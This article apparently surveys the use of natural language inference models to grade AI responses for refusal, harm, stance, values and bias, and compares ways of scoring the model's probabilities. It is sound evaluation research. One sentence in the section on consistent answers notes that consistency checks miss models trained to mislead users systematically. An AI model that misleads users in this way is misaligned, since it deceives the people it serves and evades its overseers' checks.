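When an NLI model checks a summary, the source is the premise and the summary is the hypothesis. Most graders of values and safety instead use the generated response as the premise and a fixed sentence about it, such as "This response declines the request," as the hypothesis.

The reversal gives the evaluator much more influence over the score. A summary checker gets a new hypothesis with every summary, and the source contains the evidence for judging it. After the reversal, the evaluator writes a single sentence as the hypothesis, and the model receives no other definition of the property, so any flaw in that sentence affects every score.

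The order of the two texts matters because entailment runs in one direction. "Slip two sleeping pills into his drink" entails "This response describes drugging someone", but a description of drugging someone doesn't entail that particular instruction. An evaluator who swaps the inputs by mistake will still get three plausible-looking probabilities.

The table gives a possible hypothesis for each of six properties.

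| Property | Premise | Hypothesis | What the input leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The source | The response itself | Whether the source is right |
| Refusal | The response | "This response declines the request." | The request |
| Harmfulness | The response | "This response gives usable instructions for injuring people." | The request and outside facts |
| Agreement with a statement | The response | "The author of this response believes that taxes should rise." | Tone and earlier conversation |
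| Expression of a value | The response | "This response treats family as more important than work." | Values that readers infer from background knowledge |
| Compliance with a written rule | The response | "This response gives medical advice." (entailment means a violation) | The rule's definitions and exceptions |

Social bias isn't in the table because it often appears only when an evaluator compares the entailment scores of several responses.

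Groundedness keeps the original order of premise and hypothesis, but some cases are still difficult. A source that reports critics calling a drug unsafe doesn't entail that the drug is unsafe. "If the merger goes ahead, 200 jobs will go" doesn't entail that 200 jobs will go. A sarcastic review that begins "Wonderful, another six-hour delay" doesn't support the claim that the passenger enjoyed the delay.

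### Refusal and partial compliance

Refusals tend to use stock phrases, so even simple methods detect them well. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two automatic detectors with three human annotators on responses to 450 prompts. Phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of responses (kappa 0.80), and WildGuard, a classifier trained on safety labels, agreed on 96.3% (kappa 0.93). An NLI model would have to do better than phrase matching to be worth running.

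Those figures cover only the responses on which the annotators agreed. They disagreed about responses that contained a request for clarification, or a stated limitation followed by some help. WildGuard labelled these as refusals.

An NLI grader can represent partial compliance if the evaluator writes two hypotheses. For example, the response "I can't recommend picking a lock, but most people use a tension wrench and a rake" entails both "This response declines the request" and "This response explains how to pick a lock." The model scores each hypothesis separately, so the evaluator can distinguish a full refusal from a refusal followed by help. The response would count as a refusal if the evaluator used only the first hypothesis.

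Mixed responses of this kind can outnumber full compliance. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), 86% of responses to adversarial prompts were refusals, 9.6% were partial refusals and 3.8% complied fully. A classifier that combined keywords with a language model had an F1 score above 98% on refusals and about 92% on average across the three classes, weighted by class size. If the weights match the percentages above, its F1 averaged 55–60% on the other two classes, which matter most for safety.

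Some responses fail to comply without declining, for example by answering a different question. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) labels explicit and implicit non-compliance separately, and a language model judge matched the human labels for both with a kappa of 0.88. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) defines refusal more broadly. Its annotators chose "compliance" only if the response had substantial content that resolved the user's request, and everything else, even nonsense, counted as refusal. Under that definition, a response that gives a cake recipe when asked for malware is a refusal. But the recipe doesn't entail "This response declines the request", so a grader using that hypothesis would disagree with the benchmark even if the NLI model made no mistakes.

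The reason for a refusal can matter too. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) counts a response as a safety refusal only when the model objects because the request is harmful, illegal, dangerous, unethical or disallowed, so "I can't open attachments" would not count. A hypothesis for this property has to include the reason, as in "This response declines the request because it is dangerous or wrong."

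### Harm that depends on the request

The response "Yes, and double the amount if nothing has changed by evening" is harmless if the user asked about watering a houseplant but could be fatal if the user asked about heart medication. A grader that sees only the response cannot distinguish the two cases.

Judges based on general language models are usually given the request along with the response. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), the judge labels a response harmful only if it contains concrete, usable information that materially helps with the harmful request. It labels refusals, corrections and broad discussion safe. Whether a response meets this definition of harm depends on the request, so a fixed sentence about the response can't express it.

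An evaluator could add the request to the premise: "A user asked how to make a pipe bomb. The assistant replied that …" The premise would then mention a pipe bomb whatever the assistant replied, and the user's words may affect the model's score. *When Do Model Internals Help?* instructs its judge to ignore the harmful intent in the request and consider only what the response supplies, but a standard NLI model has no input for such an instruction.

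The alternative is to put the request into the hypothesis, as in "This response explains how to make a pipe bomb." This is probably the safer choice for a benchmark with a few hundred requests, because someone can write and check each hypothesis by hand. However, the hypothesis then changes with each request, so a score of 0.7 on one request may not mean the same as 0.7 on another.

Neither solution supplies outside facts, so the grader could still miss that directions for mixing certain cleaning products are dangerous. Fiction can cause the opposite error, because a murder mystery may entail "This response describes a poisoning" without containing anything that would help someone commit one. A hypothesis about usable instructions is better for fiction, but the model still has to judge whether the method in the story would work.

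### Written rules

A developer may want to know whether responses follow a rule such as "Do not give medical advice, except to suggest seeing a doctor." It makes more sense to test for the forbidden act and treat entailment as a violation than to use the hypothesis "This response contains no medical advice". That hypothesis is true of a bread recipe, but the model may label it neutral because the recipe doesn't mention medical advice. The drawback of testing for the forbidden act is that a neutral label covers both responses that clearly comply and responses the model can't interpret.

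Exceptions need further hypotheses, such as "The only advice in this response is to see a doctor", and a procedure for combining the answers. Real policies have many definitions and exceptions, so the number of hypotheses grows quickly. The judge in *Before Retrieval Begins* instead receives the full usage policy, the requested behaviour, the response and any relevant context, and gives a score from 1 to 5. This design is simpler for long rules, although the judge may still misread the policy.

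### Combining hypotheses to detect hate speech

*Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection* (Goldzycher and Schneider, 2022) tested how much adding hypotheses can help. It used a BART model trained on MNLI and evaluated it on two datasets. HateCheck has 3,728 constructed sentences, covering many kinds of hate speech and harmless text that resembles it. ETHOS has 997 comments from YouTube and Reddit.

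With the single hypothesis "That contains hate speech.", the model classified 79.4% of HateCheck correctly, compared with 76.6% for Google Jigsaw's Perspective, a system built to detect abusive text. But it labelled every example of counterspeech (text that condemns hate speech) as hate speech. It was right on only 8% of insults aimed at individuals, which HateCheck doesn't count as hate speech, and on 33% of sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as a statement that no member of a group deserves to die. The model seems to have detected hostile content regardless of who held the view or whom it targeted.

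Goldzycher and Schneider added a strategy for each of four kinds of error. The first checks the target. Write $m(p, h) = 1$ if the model predicts that premise $p$ entails hypothesis $h$, and 0 otherwise. For a text $t$, the main hypothesis $h_0$ and a set of hypotheses $h_g$ such as "This text is about Muslims.", the verdict is

$$y = m(t, h_0) \cdot \max_g m(t, h_g)$$

The text counts as hate speech only if the model accepts the main hypothesis and at least one hypothesis about a protected group.

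The counterspeech filter applies to text with quotation marks. It separates the quotation $q$ from the surrounding text $r$ and puts the placeholder [X] where the quotation was. The model then tests whether the quotation is hate speech, and whether the surrounding text entails $h_s$, "This text supports [X].":

$$y = m(q, h_0) \cdot m(r, h_s)$$

Suppose a post says that statements like "immigrants are scum" are hurtful. The quotation is hate speech, but the rest of the post doesn't support it, so the verdict is 0.

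Another filter looks for slurs that members of a group have reclaimed, by testing "This text is about myself." The last strategy looks for comparisons with animals such as rats or apes, and can change a verdict from harmless to hateful. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Hypotheses used | HateCheck | ETHOS |
|---|---|---|
| Main hypothesis only | 79.4 | 69.6 |
| With target check | 82.7 | 78.7 |
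| With counterspeech filter | 84.0 | 69.6 |
| With reclaimed-slur filter | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| With animal comparisons | 79.6 | 69.5 |
| With all four | 87.3 | 79.6 |

The combined system nearly matched the 80.0% score of a BERT model trained on ETHOS. Most of the gain on ETHOS came from the target check, which brought the model closer to the dataset's definition of hate speech. The check also introduced errors, because the model didn't always detect a group when the text only implied it or used a slur. On HateCheck, accuracy on hateful sentences with slurs fell from 85% to 73% with all four strategies in use.

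The counterspeech filter raised accuracy on quoted counterspeech in HateCheck from 0% to 100%, but it changed nothing on ETHOS. It also ignores hate speech outside the quotation marks, so it could miss a post that quotes an insult, disapproves of it, and then attacks the same group. When Goldzycher and Schneider also tested the surrounding text for hate speech, the whole improvement disappeared. They suggest that the model misclassified counterspeech as hate because of its angry tone.

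A later study of five languages, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection* (2023), found that three of the four strategies clearly helped on translated versions of HateCheck but mostly made performance slightly worse on real posts. The strategies had come from an analysis of errors on the English HateCheck, so they were partly fitted to that test.

Other kinds of model also confuse quoting harmful words with using them. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* that Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of counterspeech as hateful, and GPT-4 flagged 9%. One trained classifier flagged 98% of posts correcting a false claim as misinformation. The researchers also note that people writing online often leave out quotation marks, which may explain why the filter had no effect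 on ETHOS. A safety grader would make the same error if it penalised a chatbot for quoting an abusive message while explaining what is wrong with it.

### Small changes in wording

Goldzycher and Schneider chose their main hypothesis after testing many wordings. "That example is hate speech." reached 66.6% accuracy on HateCheck, 13 points below the best wording. Labeling every sentence hateful would have reached 68.8%.

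Yuzbashyan, Banar and colleagues (2023), in *An Exploration of Zero-Shot Natural Language Inference-Based Hate Speech Detection*, tried 111 hypotheses with three NLI models on four datasets. For one model, changing "This text contains xenophobic content" to "It contains xenophobic content" reduced macro F1 from 67 to 53. *Analysis of Socially Unacceptable Discourse with Zero-shot Learning* (2024) found that changing the verb could shift average F1 by about 20 points, and that the best template varied by model, with three different ones across the four NLI models tested.

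A more serious problem is that a search for the highest-scoring wording can select a sentence that describes a different property. When Yuzbashyan and colleagues tested hypotheses on Facebook comments about migrants, the best targeted hypothesis for one model was "This text is misandric", meaning prejudiced against men. It scored 75, compared with 62 for "This text is hostile to migrants". The model can't have been using the sentence's ordinary meaning. Perhaps it responded to general hostility, or the unusual word shifted the scores so that the fixed cutoff of 0.5 happened to separate the comments well.

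Evaluators should write several hypotheses that all state the intended definition, and use labelled examples only to choose among them. Yuzbashyan and colleagues found that a hypothesis's performance carried over better between datasets than between models, so evaluators should repeat this selection whenever they change the model.

### Few checks against human labels

Studies that directly validate NLI models as graders of refusal or harmfulness in chatbot responses are hard to find. The refusal studies above compared people with phrase matching, trained classifiers and LLM judges. *A Framework for Evaluating Safety Risks in Real-World LLM Applications* (2025) lists the same three methods as the common ways to detect refusals and doesn't mention NLI.

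The closest case is *GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024), which used GPT-3.5 to write new test sentences for hate speech detectors and BART-MNLI to check that each sentence was of the requested kind. For a harmless sentence that negates a hateful one, BART-MNLI first tested the hypothesis "That text contains a negation." The program then removed the negation words and tested whether the remaining text was hate speech. A sentence had to pass both tests. The filter kept 4,731 of 5,874 sentences.

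Jin and colleagues report that crowdworkers judged the resulting sentences to be of high quality. This is encouraging, but it reflects GPT-3.5's writing as well as the filter's accuracy. The test sentences were also short and written for the test, unlike most chatbot responses. Hate speech is also only one kind of harm. Under HateCheck's definition, a message urging an individual to commit suicide is "non-hateful" if it doesn't target a protected group.

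There is therefore little evidence that an NLI model's score for "This response is harmful" agrees with human judgment. The hate speech results show that the method can work for a narrow, well-defined kind of content, but they are weak evidence that it can recognise dangerous instructions.

### Agreement with a statement

An evaluator who wants to know whether a response agrees that taxes should rise can use the statement itself as the hypothesis, "Taxes should rise", or a sentence about the author, "The author believes that taxes should rise". The first is closer to ordinary NLI data, but strictly, "I think taxes should rise" doesn't entail it, because the response can be true even if taxes shouldn't rise. The second is about the author's opinion, which is what graders of political stance need to measure.

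Neither wording guarantees that the model will classify reported or hypothetical views correctly. For example, "Many economists think taxes should rise" doesn't express the author's own opinion, and "If the deficit doubles, taxes should rise" expresses only a conditional one. Irony is harder still, because the intended meaning of "Sure, higher taxes have never hurt anyone" is the opposite of its literal meaning.

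*Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a similar task, using 900 Reddit comments about three false claims. People had labelled each comment as believing the claim, correcting it or doing neither. BART-MNLI had a macro F1 of 0.33, the same as random guessing on three classes of equal size. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.50, and a RoBERTa model trained on such comments scored 0.62. This result doesn't support the paper's description of BART-MNLI as a strong baseline for its cost.

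The wording of the hypotheses was part of the cause. The template was "This text is about …" and the labels were phrases such as "spreads misinformation", so the hypotheses were ungrammatical. They also described the text's topic, and a comment that corrects misinformation has the same topic as one that spreads it.

More specific labels raised BART-MNLI's score from 0.31 to 0.54 on the claim that a billionaire couple owns almost all of California's water, but made almost no difference on the other two claims. For the water claim, "outrage" was one of the labels that counted as belief. The annotators' guidelines also described belief in this claim as public outrage, so the label matched how they had sorted the comments. But someone who doesn't believe the claim can be outraged that others are spreading it, so the model may have become better at predicting the annotators' labels without becoming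 better at detecting belief.

Human annotators found sarcasm difficult too. They agreed well overall (kappa 0.75) and seldom confused belief with correction, but when they did, the comment was usually sarcastic or ironic. The annotators, like the models, had each comment without the surrounding thread, so some of the information needed to recognise a joke may have been missing.

### Values that the text implies

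SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, had a 2023 task on finding the often unstated values behind written arguments, with 20 categories such as tradition, achievement and concern for nature. *Søren Kierkegaard at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Talavera Cepeda, Pauli and Assent, 2023) turned this into an NLI task by pairing each argument with 20 descriptions, such as "This sentence is about having wealth." *Epicurus at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (2023) took a similar approach, with definitions based on survey questions and annotation instructions.

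The labels show how much the task differs from ordinary entailment. One argument said that payday loans make society poorer because of their "crazy payback rates", and one of its correct descriptions was about "having equality, being just or having peace". The argument mentions none of these, so a reader has to infer that someone who objects to poverty cares about equality.

Talavera Cepeda and colleagues therefore took a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI and trained it further on thousands of the competition's arguments, rather than relying on zero-shot classification. It had an F1 score of 0.49, compared with 0.42 for the organisers' BERT model and 0.56 for the best entry. Its scores on individual values ranged from 0.77 for concern for nature to 0.15 for dependability, and were generally higher for values with more training examples. The researchers didn't test how much the NLI format or the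 earlier NLI training contributed, so the result doesn't show that either helped.

The template may also be a reasonable way to identify a response's topic but a poor way to grade its author's values. For example, a response that ridicules tradition is still about tradition, so it might score highly on "This sentence is about respecting traditions."

Benkler, Friedman and colleagues (2024), in *Recognizing Value Resonance with Resonance-Tuned RoBERTa*, argue that the relation between a text and a value is resonance, not entailment. A text resonates with a value if a person who believed the text would most likely hold the value, and conflicts with it if that person would most likely oppose it. In their example, "I work so much that I never get to see my family. I'm quitting!" entails that somebody is quitting a job. It also resonates with "Work should not come before family", which the speaker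 never says.

Benkler and colleagues compared models on 333 pairs from a dataset based on the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. The best of five entailment models had an accuracy of 0.64, GPT-3.5 with its best prompt 0.83, and a RoBERTa model trained for resonance 0.98. Since 217 of the pairs were neutral, always answering "neutral" would have scored 0.65, so the entailment models were of little use here.

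They also tested whether better wording would solve the problem. With the values rewritten in a standard form, the best entailment model scored 0.70. Adding "The author believes" raised that to 0.72, and "The text expresses that" lowered it to 0.68. Making the hypothesis explicitly about the author changed little, at least for this task.

The comparison is good evidence that off-the-shelf NLI models miss implied values, but weaker evidence that resonance is a separate relation from entailment. Training a model on examples of a task nearly always improves its score on that task. MiniCheck did far better than ordinary NLI models at checking claims, yet claim checking is still a form of entailment. NLI labels also record what an ordinary reader would infer, and that reader might well infer that the speaker values family over work. The problem for an evaluator is that the standard training data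 doesn't teach models to make this kind of inference.

The score of 0.98 is also specific to the dataset. The training and test pairs came from the same collection, in which each text was written with a particular value in mind. On arguments from the SemEval data, GPT-3.5 was more accurate than the version of the model trained only on the original collection. Benkler and colleagues say that the results don't show how well the model would work on real cultural texts, and that it isn't ready for wide use.

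Training a model specifically on values doesn't guarantee a valid score either. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces Kaleido, a model that estimates whether a value, right or duty is relevant to a situation, and whether it supports or opposes the action. For example, honesty is relevant to lying to protect a friend's feelings, and opposes it. Kaleido is based on Flan-T5, a general language model, and isn't an NLI model. Its relevance score is the probability it gives to the answer "relevant".

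To test the score, the researchers collected 18 human ratings for each of 700 values, rights and duties. The score's correlation with the share of people who considered an item relevant was only 0.25 to 0.31, depending on model size, and was lowest for the largest version. The model's judgments of support and opposition did much better, with people accepting about 92% of those from the main version.

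Sorensen and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to how they trained the model. The relevant examples were values that GPT-4 had listed for a given situation, and the irrelevant ones were values it had listed for other situations. Kaleido therefore learned to predict whether GPT-4 would mention a value, which is related to whether people would find it relevant but not the same. The test may also have been unusually hard, because if GPT-4 had proposed all 700 items for their situations, few would have been clearly irrelevant. Even so, an evaluator who assumed that the "relevant" score measured relevance as people judge it would have misinterpreted it.

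## Turning three probabilities into one score

An NLI model produces three probabilities, but an evaluator usually wants one number or verdict for each response. Researchers convert the probabilities in several ways and seldom explain their choice, even though it can determine which of two responses or models scores higher.

### What to do with the neutral label

The common formulas differ mainly in how they count the neutral probability. The entailment probability, $p_E$, gives no credit for it, so a claim that the source never mentions scores as low as one that the source contradicts. The non-contradiction probability, $1 - p_C$, gives full credit. The difference $p_E - p_C$ gives half credit, because rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 turns it into $p_E + \tfrac{1}{2}p_N$. A fourth formula drops neutral altogether and rescales the other two probabilities so that they sum to one:

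$$\frac{p_E}{p_E + p_C}$$

In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) call this last formula contrasted entailment. They list $p_E$, $1 - p_C$ and contrasted entailment as options for scoring long answers, and trace all three to earlier methods.

Three invented responses show how much the choice matters:

| Response | $p_E$ | $p_N$ | $p_C$ | $p_E - p_C$ | $1 - p_C$ | $p_E/(p_E + p_C)$ | Top label |
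|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.53 | Entailment |
| B | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.97 | Neutral |
| C | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.80 | Neutral |

Response A has the highest entailment probability, but B scores higher on the difference. Response C is almost certainly neutral, yet it scores much higher than A under the formula that leaves out the neutral probability.

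The right formula depends on what a neutral label means for the property. For groundedness, neutral should count against the response, as it does in *TRUE*, so $p_E$ is a sensible score. $p_E$ is also sensible for the hypothesis "This response gives usable instructions for injuring people", because both neutral and contradiction suggest that the response is harmless. For agreement with a political statement, neutral may mean that the response takes no side, so a score halfway between agreement and disagreement is reasonable.

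Results from *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings* (2026) show the same problem with real data. The researchers used an NLI model to compare 100 sentences from each of four language models with authoritative sources. They scored contradiction labels as 1, neutral as 3 and entailment as 5. The entailment and neutral shares below for Mistral-7B and Llama-3 are calculated from the published averages.

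| Model | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 22% | 35% | 43% | 2.58 |
| Mistral-7B | 1% | 74% | 25% | 2.52 |
| Llama-3 | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.50 |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 62% | 38% | 2.24 |

Gemini Pro has the best mean score but also the most contradictions, so an evaluator who counted only contradictions would rank it last. In the mean, an entailed sentence cancels out a contradicted one, which makes little sense if the purpose is to avoid giving people false health information. Gemini Pro's lead over Mistral-7B is also much too small to be meaningful with 100 sentences per model.

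Some researchers use more elaborate formulas. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) runs the NLI model in both directions, takes the higher entailment probability, and subtracts a penalty for contradiction only if entailment exceeds a small threshold. Under this rule, a slight increase in entailment could lower the score by triggering the penalty. The paper does not calibrate the scores and uses them only for relative comparisons.

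### Top labels and cutoffs

Evaluators who need a verdict can take the label with the highest probability or set a cutoff for the score. These rules can give different verdicts. An entailment probability above 0.5 always makes entailment the top label, but response A in the first table misses a cutoff of 0.5 even though entailment is its top label. Both rules also discard information. With a cutoff of 0.5, a score of 0.51 gets the same verdict as 0.99 and the opposite verdict from 0.49.

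There is no particular reason to use a cutoff of 0.5 when the model grades something it wasn't trained on. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, point out that the same score can behave differently across subjects and language models, which makes cutoffs chosen without labelled data unreliable. They used labelled answers from the same subject area to train small classifiers that combine several scores, including non-contradiction probabilities. The best combination ranked answers more accurately than the best single score in 30 of 32 settings. Improvements appeared with as few as 100 labelled answers but were often modest, such as an increase in ROC AUC from 0.87 to 0.89 for code written by one model.

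An evaluator with a single NLI score could also use 100 labelled responses to check a cutoff, but a random sample may contain too few positive cases. If 8% of responses are harmful, the sample will include about eight of them, which gives only a very rough estimate of the share the grader catches. The evaluator would do better to label more responses that score near the cutoff, along with some already suspected of being harmful, and then correct for the uneven sampling.

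### SelfCheckGPT

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) used NLI to look for false statements without a source to check against. They reasoned that a language model will usually repeat a fact it learned in training, but that the details it invents will vary between answers. They therefore gave the model the same prompt another 20 times, with random sampling, and measured how far the new answers contradicted each sentence of the original answer.

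The NLI model takes a new answer as the premise and the original sentence as the hypothesis. SelfCheckGPT then ignores the neutral logit and computes

$$P(\text{contradict}) = \frac{e^{z_C}}{e^{z_E} + e^{z_C}}$$

The sentence's score is the average of this number over the 20 new answers. A score near 1 suggests that the sentence is false.

Suppose the original answer says that a chemist studied in Vienna, and a new answer never mentions her education. The NLI model might give logits of 0 for entailment, 4 for neutral and 1 for contradiction. With all three labels, the contradiction probability is $e^1/(e^0 + e^4 + e^1)$, or about 0.05, and neutral gets 0.94. Without neutral, the contradiction probability rises to $e^1/(e^0 + e^1)$, or 0.73, so a pair that the model classifies as neutral is scored as a probable contradiction.

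The neutral logit does not affect the second result, which would still be 0.73 if that logit were 40. The score depends only on the difference between the logits of two labels to which the model assigns low probability. Swapping those two logits would lower the score to 0.27.

Manakul and colleagues explain that their formula keeps the score between 0 and 1, but the ordinary contradiction probability is already in that range. *AGSC* (2026), a later method for long answers, gives a better reason for dropping neutral. It argues that neutral sentences are usually irrelevant or small talk, and that removing the neutral score sharpens the contrast between entailment and contradiction without reversing it. This is correct for a single pair of texts, because the larger of the two probabilities stays larger, but removing neutral can change which of two responses scores higher, as it did with A and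 C. An invented detail that no other answer mentions is also likely to be neutral, even though a hallucination detector should catch it.

SelfCheckGPT nevertheless performed well in its original test. GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, and people judged that 73% of the 1,908 sentences contained errors. The NLI scores for whole passages correlated with the human scores at 0.74, compared with 0.57 for a method based on GPT-3's probabilities for its own words. Asking a language model whether each new answer supported the sentence worked slightly better, at 0.78, but required much more computation. These results support the procedure as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of dropping the neutral probability.

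When the researchers replaced the new answers with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the NLI correlation rose to 0.79. An evaluator with a reliable source should therefore use it instead of new answers, even if the formula stays the same.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy also compares repeated answers, but it uses NLI only to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the method, which samples several answers to a question and puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. The NLI model receives the question with each answer, since "Paris" alone isn't a statement that can be true or false.

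The conversion rule is the top label, applied in both directions. If either direction comes out neutral or contradictory, the answers go into separate groups. The method then computes the entropy over the groups, which is a measure of how widely the probability is spread:

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the total probability of the answers in group $c$. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). Counting these as three separate answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33, which better reflects how little the answers differ in meaning. If every answer falls into one group, the entropy is zero.

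*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested six language models on five sets of questions, from trivia to biology and arithmetic, with ten answers per question. Semantic entropy, which needed no labelled examples, predicted which answers were wrong with an average ROC AUC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer, scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698.

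Grouping is the step most likely to introduce errors. Kuhn and colleagues manually checked 300 generated answers and found that the NLI model's decisions were correct for 92.7% on one dataset and 95.5% on another. But requiring entailment in both directions can be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a television service had launched, and some answers said 1998 while others said 1 October 1998. Entailment runs only from the full date to the year, so the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes another case, where two accurate descriptions of heating ice failed the test because they presented the information in different orders.

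Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 rather than a dedicated NLI model for their main results because its entailment decisions agreed well with people's. But the advantage of a general model may be small. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared both kinds of model with human groupings, and the NLI model matched or beat the general model on four of six agreement scores.

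### Consistent answers can be false

Farquhar and colleagues' method is meant to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily when someone asks the question again. They don't claim that consistent answers are true. The method can't detect a popular misconception that a model learned from its training data, because the model may repeat it every time. It also doesn't address models whose training has led them to mislead users systematically.

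In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated 15 extra answers to each question and separated errors that the model repeated every time from errors that varied. Semantic entropy had a ROC AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The poor result on repeated errors follows almost directly from the definition of semantic entropy, which is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, whether they are right or wrong.

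They found that larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but repeated errors were about as common or slightly more common. If this pattern continues, consistency checks will miss a growing share of the errors that remain. Comparing answers from different models may help, since Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had a repeated error.

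SelfCheckGPT has the same weakness. *Can LLMs replace Neil deGrasse Tyson?* (Bajpai, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) applied it, including the NLI version, to explanations that GPT models gave for their answers to 742 difficult yes-or-no science questions, some with no known answer. GPT-4 Turbo got about 35% of the questions wrong, yet SelfCheckGPT produced no conclusive evidence of hallucination. GPT-4 Turbo gave the most consistent answers of the 16 models in the study. A low contradiction score is therefore weak evidence that a statement is true, although a high one is a useful warning.

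### Eleven formulas for one bias test

Felkner, Lim and May compared many conversion formulas on the same data in *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025, revised January 2026). They created WinoQueer-NLI, a set of 38,144 sentence triples for measuring bias against LGBTQ+ people. Each triple has two premises, such as "Riley is nonbinary" and "Riley is cisgender", and one hypothesis, such as "Riley is just confused." The hypotheses express stereotypes taken from a survey of LGBTQ+ people. Neither premise is evidence for the hypothesis, so the correct label is always neutral.

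In this test, the researchers fine-tuned seventeen language models on MNLI and looked for bias in each model's own entailment judgments. The models ranged from BERT to Llama and Qwen models with 8 billion parameters. Because no NLI model graded another model's text, we can learn little from the results about whether a separate NLI model can detect bias in a chatbot's responses, but they do show how much a conversion formula can affect a score.

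Each of the eleven formulas gives the percentage of triples that meet a condition. In the table, E, N and C stand for the three probabilities, and "higher for the minority" means higher with the LGBTQ+ premise than with the other premise.

| Condition for counting a triple as biased | RoBERTa Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| E is higher for the minority | 72.6 | 70.9 |
| E for the minority is above 0.25 | 14.8 | 16.6 |
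| E for the minority is above 0.5 | 11.3 | 4.0 |
| E for the minority is above 0.75 | 8.7 | 1.1 |
| E − C is higher for the minority | 76.5 | 54.4 |
| E − N is higher for the minority | 36.9 | 61.7 |
| E − N − C is higher for the minority | 72.6 | 70.7 |
| E − ½N − C is higher for the minority | 76.6 | 57.0 |
| E − N − ½C is higher for the minority | 41.4 | 70.9 |
| Top label is entailment for the minority, neutral for the majority | 2.2 | 0.8 |
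| Top label is entailment for the minority, contradiction for the majority | 8.6 | 4.1 |

On the six comparisons marked "higher for the minority", a score of 50 is supposed to mean no bias. RoBERTa Large looks much more biased than Llama 3.2 1B under E − C and much less biased under E − N. The comparison also depends on the cutoff. Llama has a slightly higher number of biased triples than RoBERTa at 0.25 but a far lower number at 0.75.

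The reversal occurs because the three probabilities sum to one, so E − N equals 2E + C − 1. For a given E, a higher contradiction probability therefore raises the bias score under E − N but lowers it under E − C. Both choices are defensible, because contradiction is an error when the correct label is neutral, but rejecting a stereotype does less harm than affirming it. A researcher has to decide which of these matters before the score has a clear meaning.

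Because the three probabilities sum to 1, E − N − C equals 2E − 1, so comparing it between the two premises should always give the same result as comparing E. The published scores match for nine of the seventeen models, but for GPT-2 XL they are 60.5 and 66.5. Rounding is the likely cause, because a tiny numerical error can decide which premise scores higher when their probabilities are almost identical. These formulas count a difference of 0.00001 as much as a difference of 0.5.

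Felkner and colleagues used R-squared to measure how well the formulas agreed. R-squared is the share of the variation in one score explained by a straight-line relationship with another. Only ten of the 55 pairs of formulas reached 0.5. Some disagreement is reasonable, because the cutoff formulas ignore the majority group while others compare the two groups. Still, all eleven formulas use the same models, sentences and probabilities, and researchers could present any of them as "the NLI bias score".

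The researchers also compared the formulas with an established metric based on token probabilities, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to the same sentence about a majority group. The highest R-squared was 0.14, for E − N. The relationships for E − N and E − N − ½C were statistically significant at the 5% level, but neither would remain significant after a standard correction for testing eleven formulas.

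The comparison with token probabilities is limited evidence against NLI because that metric is itself disputed. Critics say it can't predict real harm because it is too far removed from how people use language models. Felkner and colleagues acknowledge the criticism but assume for their analysis that the metric is acceptable. A low correlation suggests that at least one of the metrics is poor, but they had no human judgments of each model's bias to show which. Asgari, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Metric and Model Agreement in Bias Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested seven bias metrics on eight models and found that even metrics of the same type often behaved independently, so NLI's disagreement with a single metric is unsurprising.

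Another test used versions of nine older models that were further trained on text about or from the LGBTQ+ community to reduce bias. Their token-probability scores fell, but their NLI scores often rose. For BERT Large Uncased, training on social media posts reduced the token-probability score from 64 to 43 and raised the E − N score from 44 to 50. Felkner and colleagues regard increases in NLI scores as a concern, but if 50 means no bias, this NLI score improved, while the token-probability score fell below 50.

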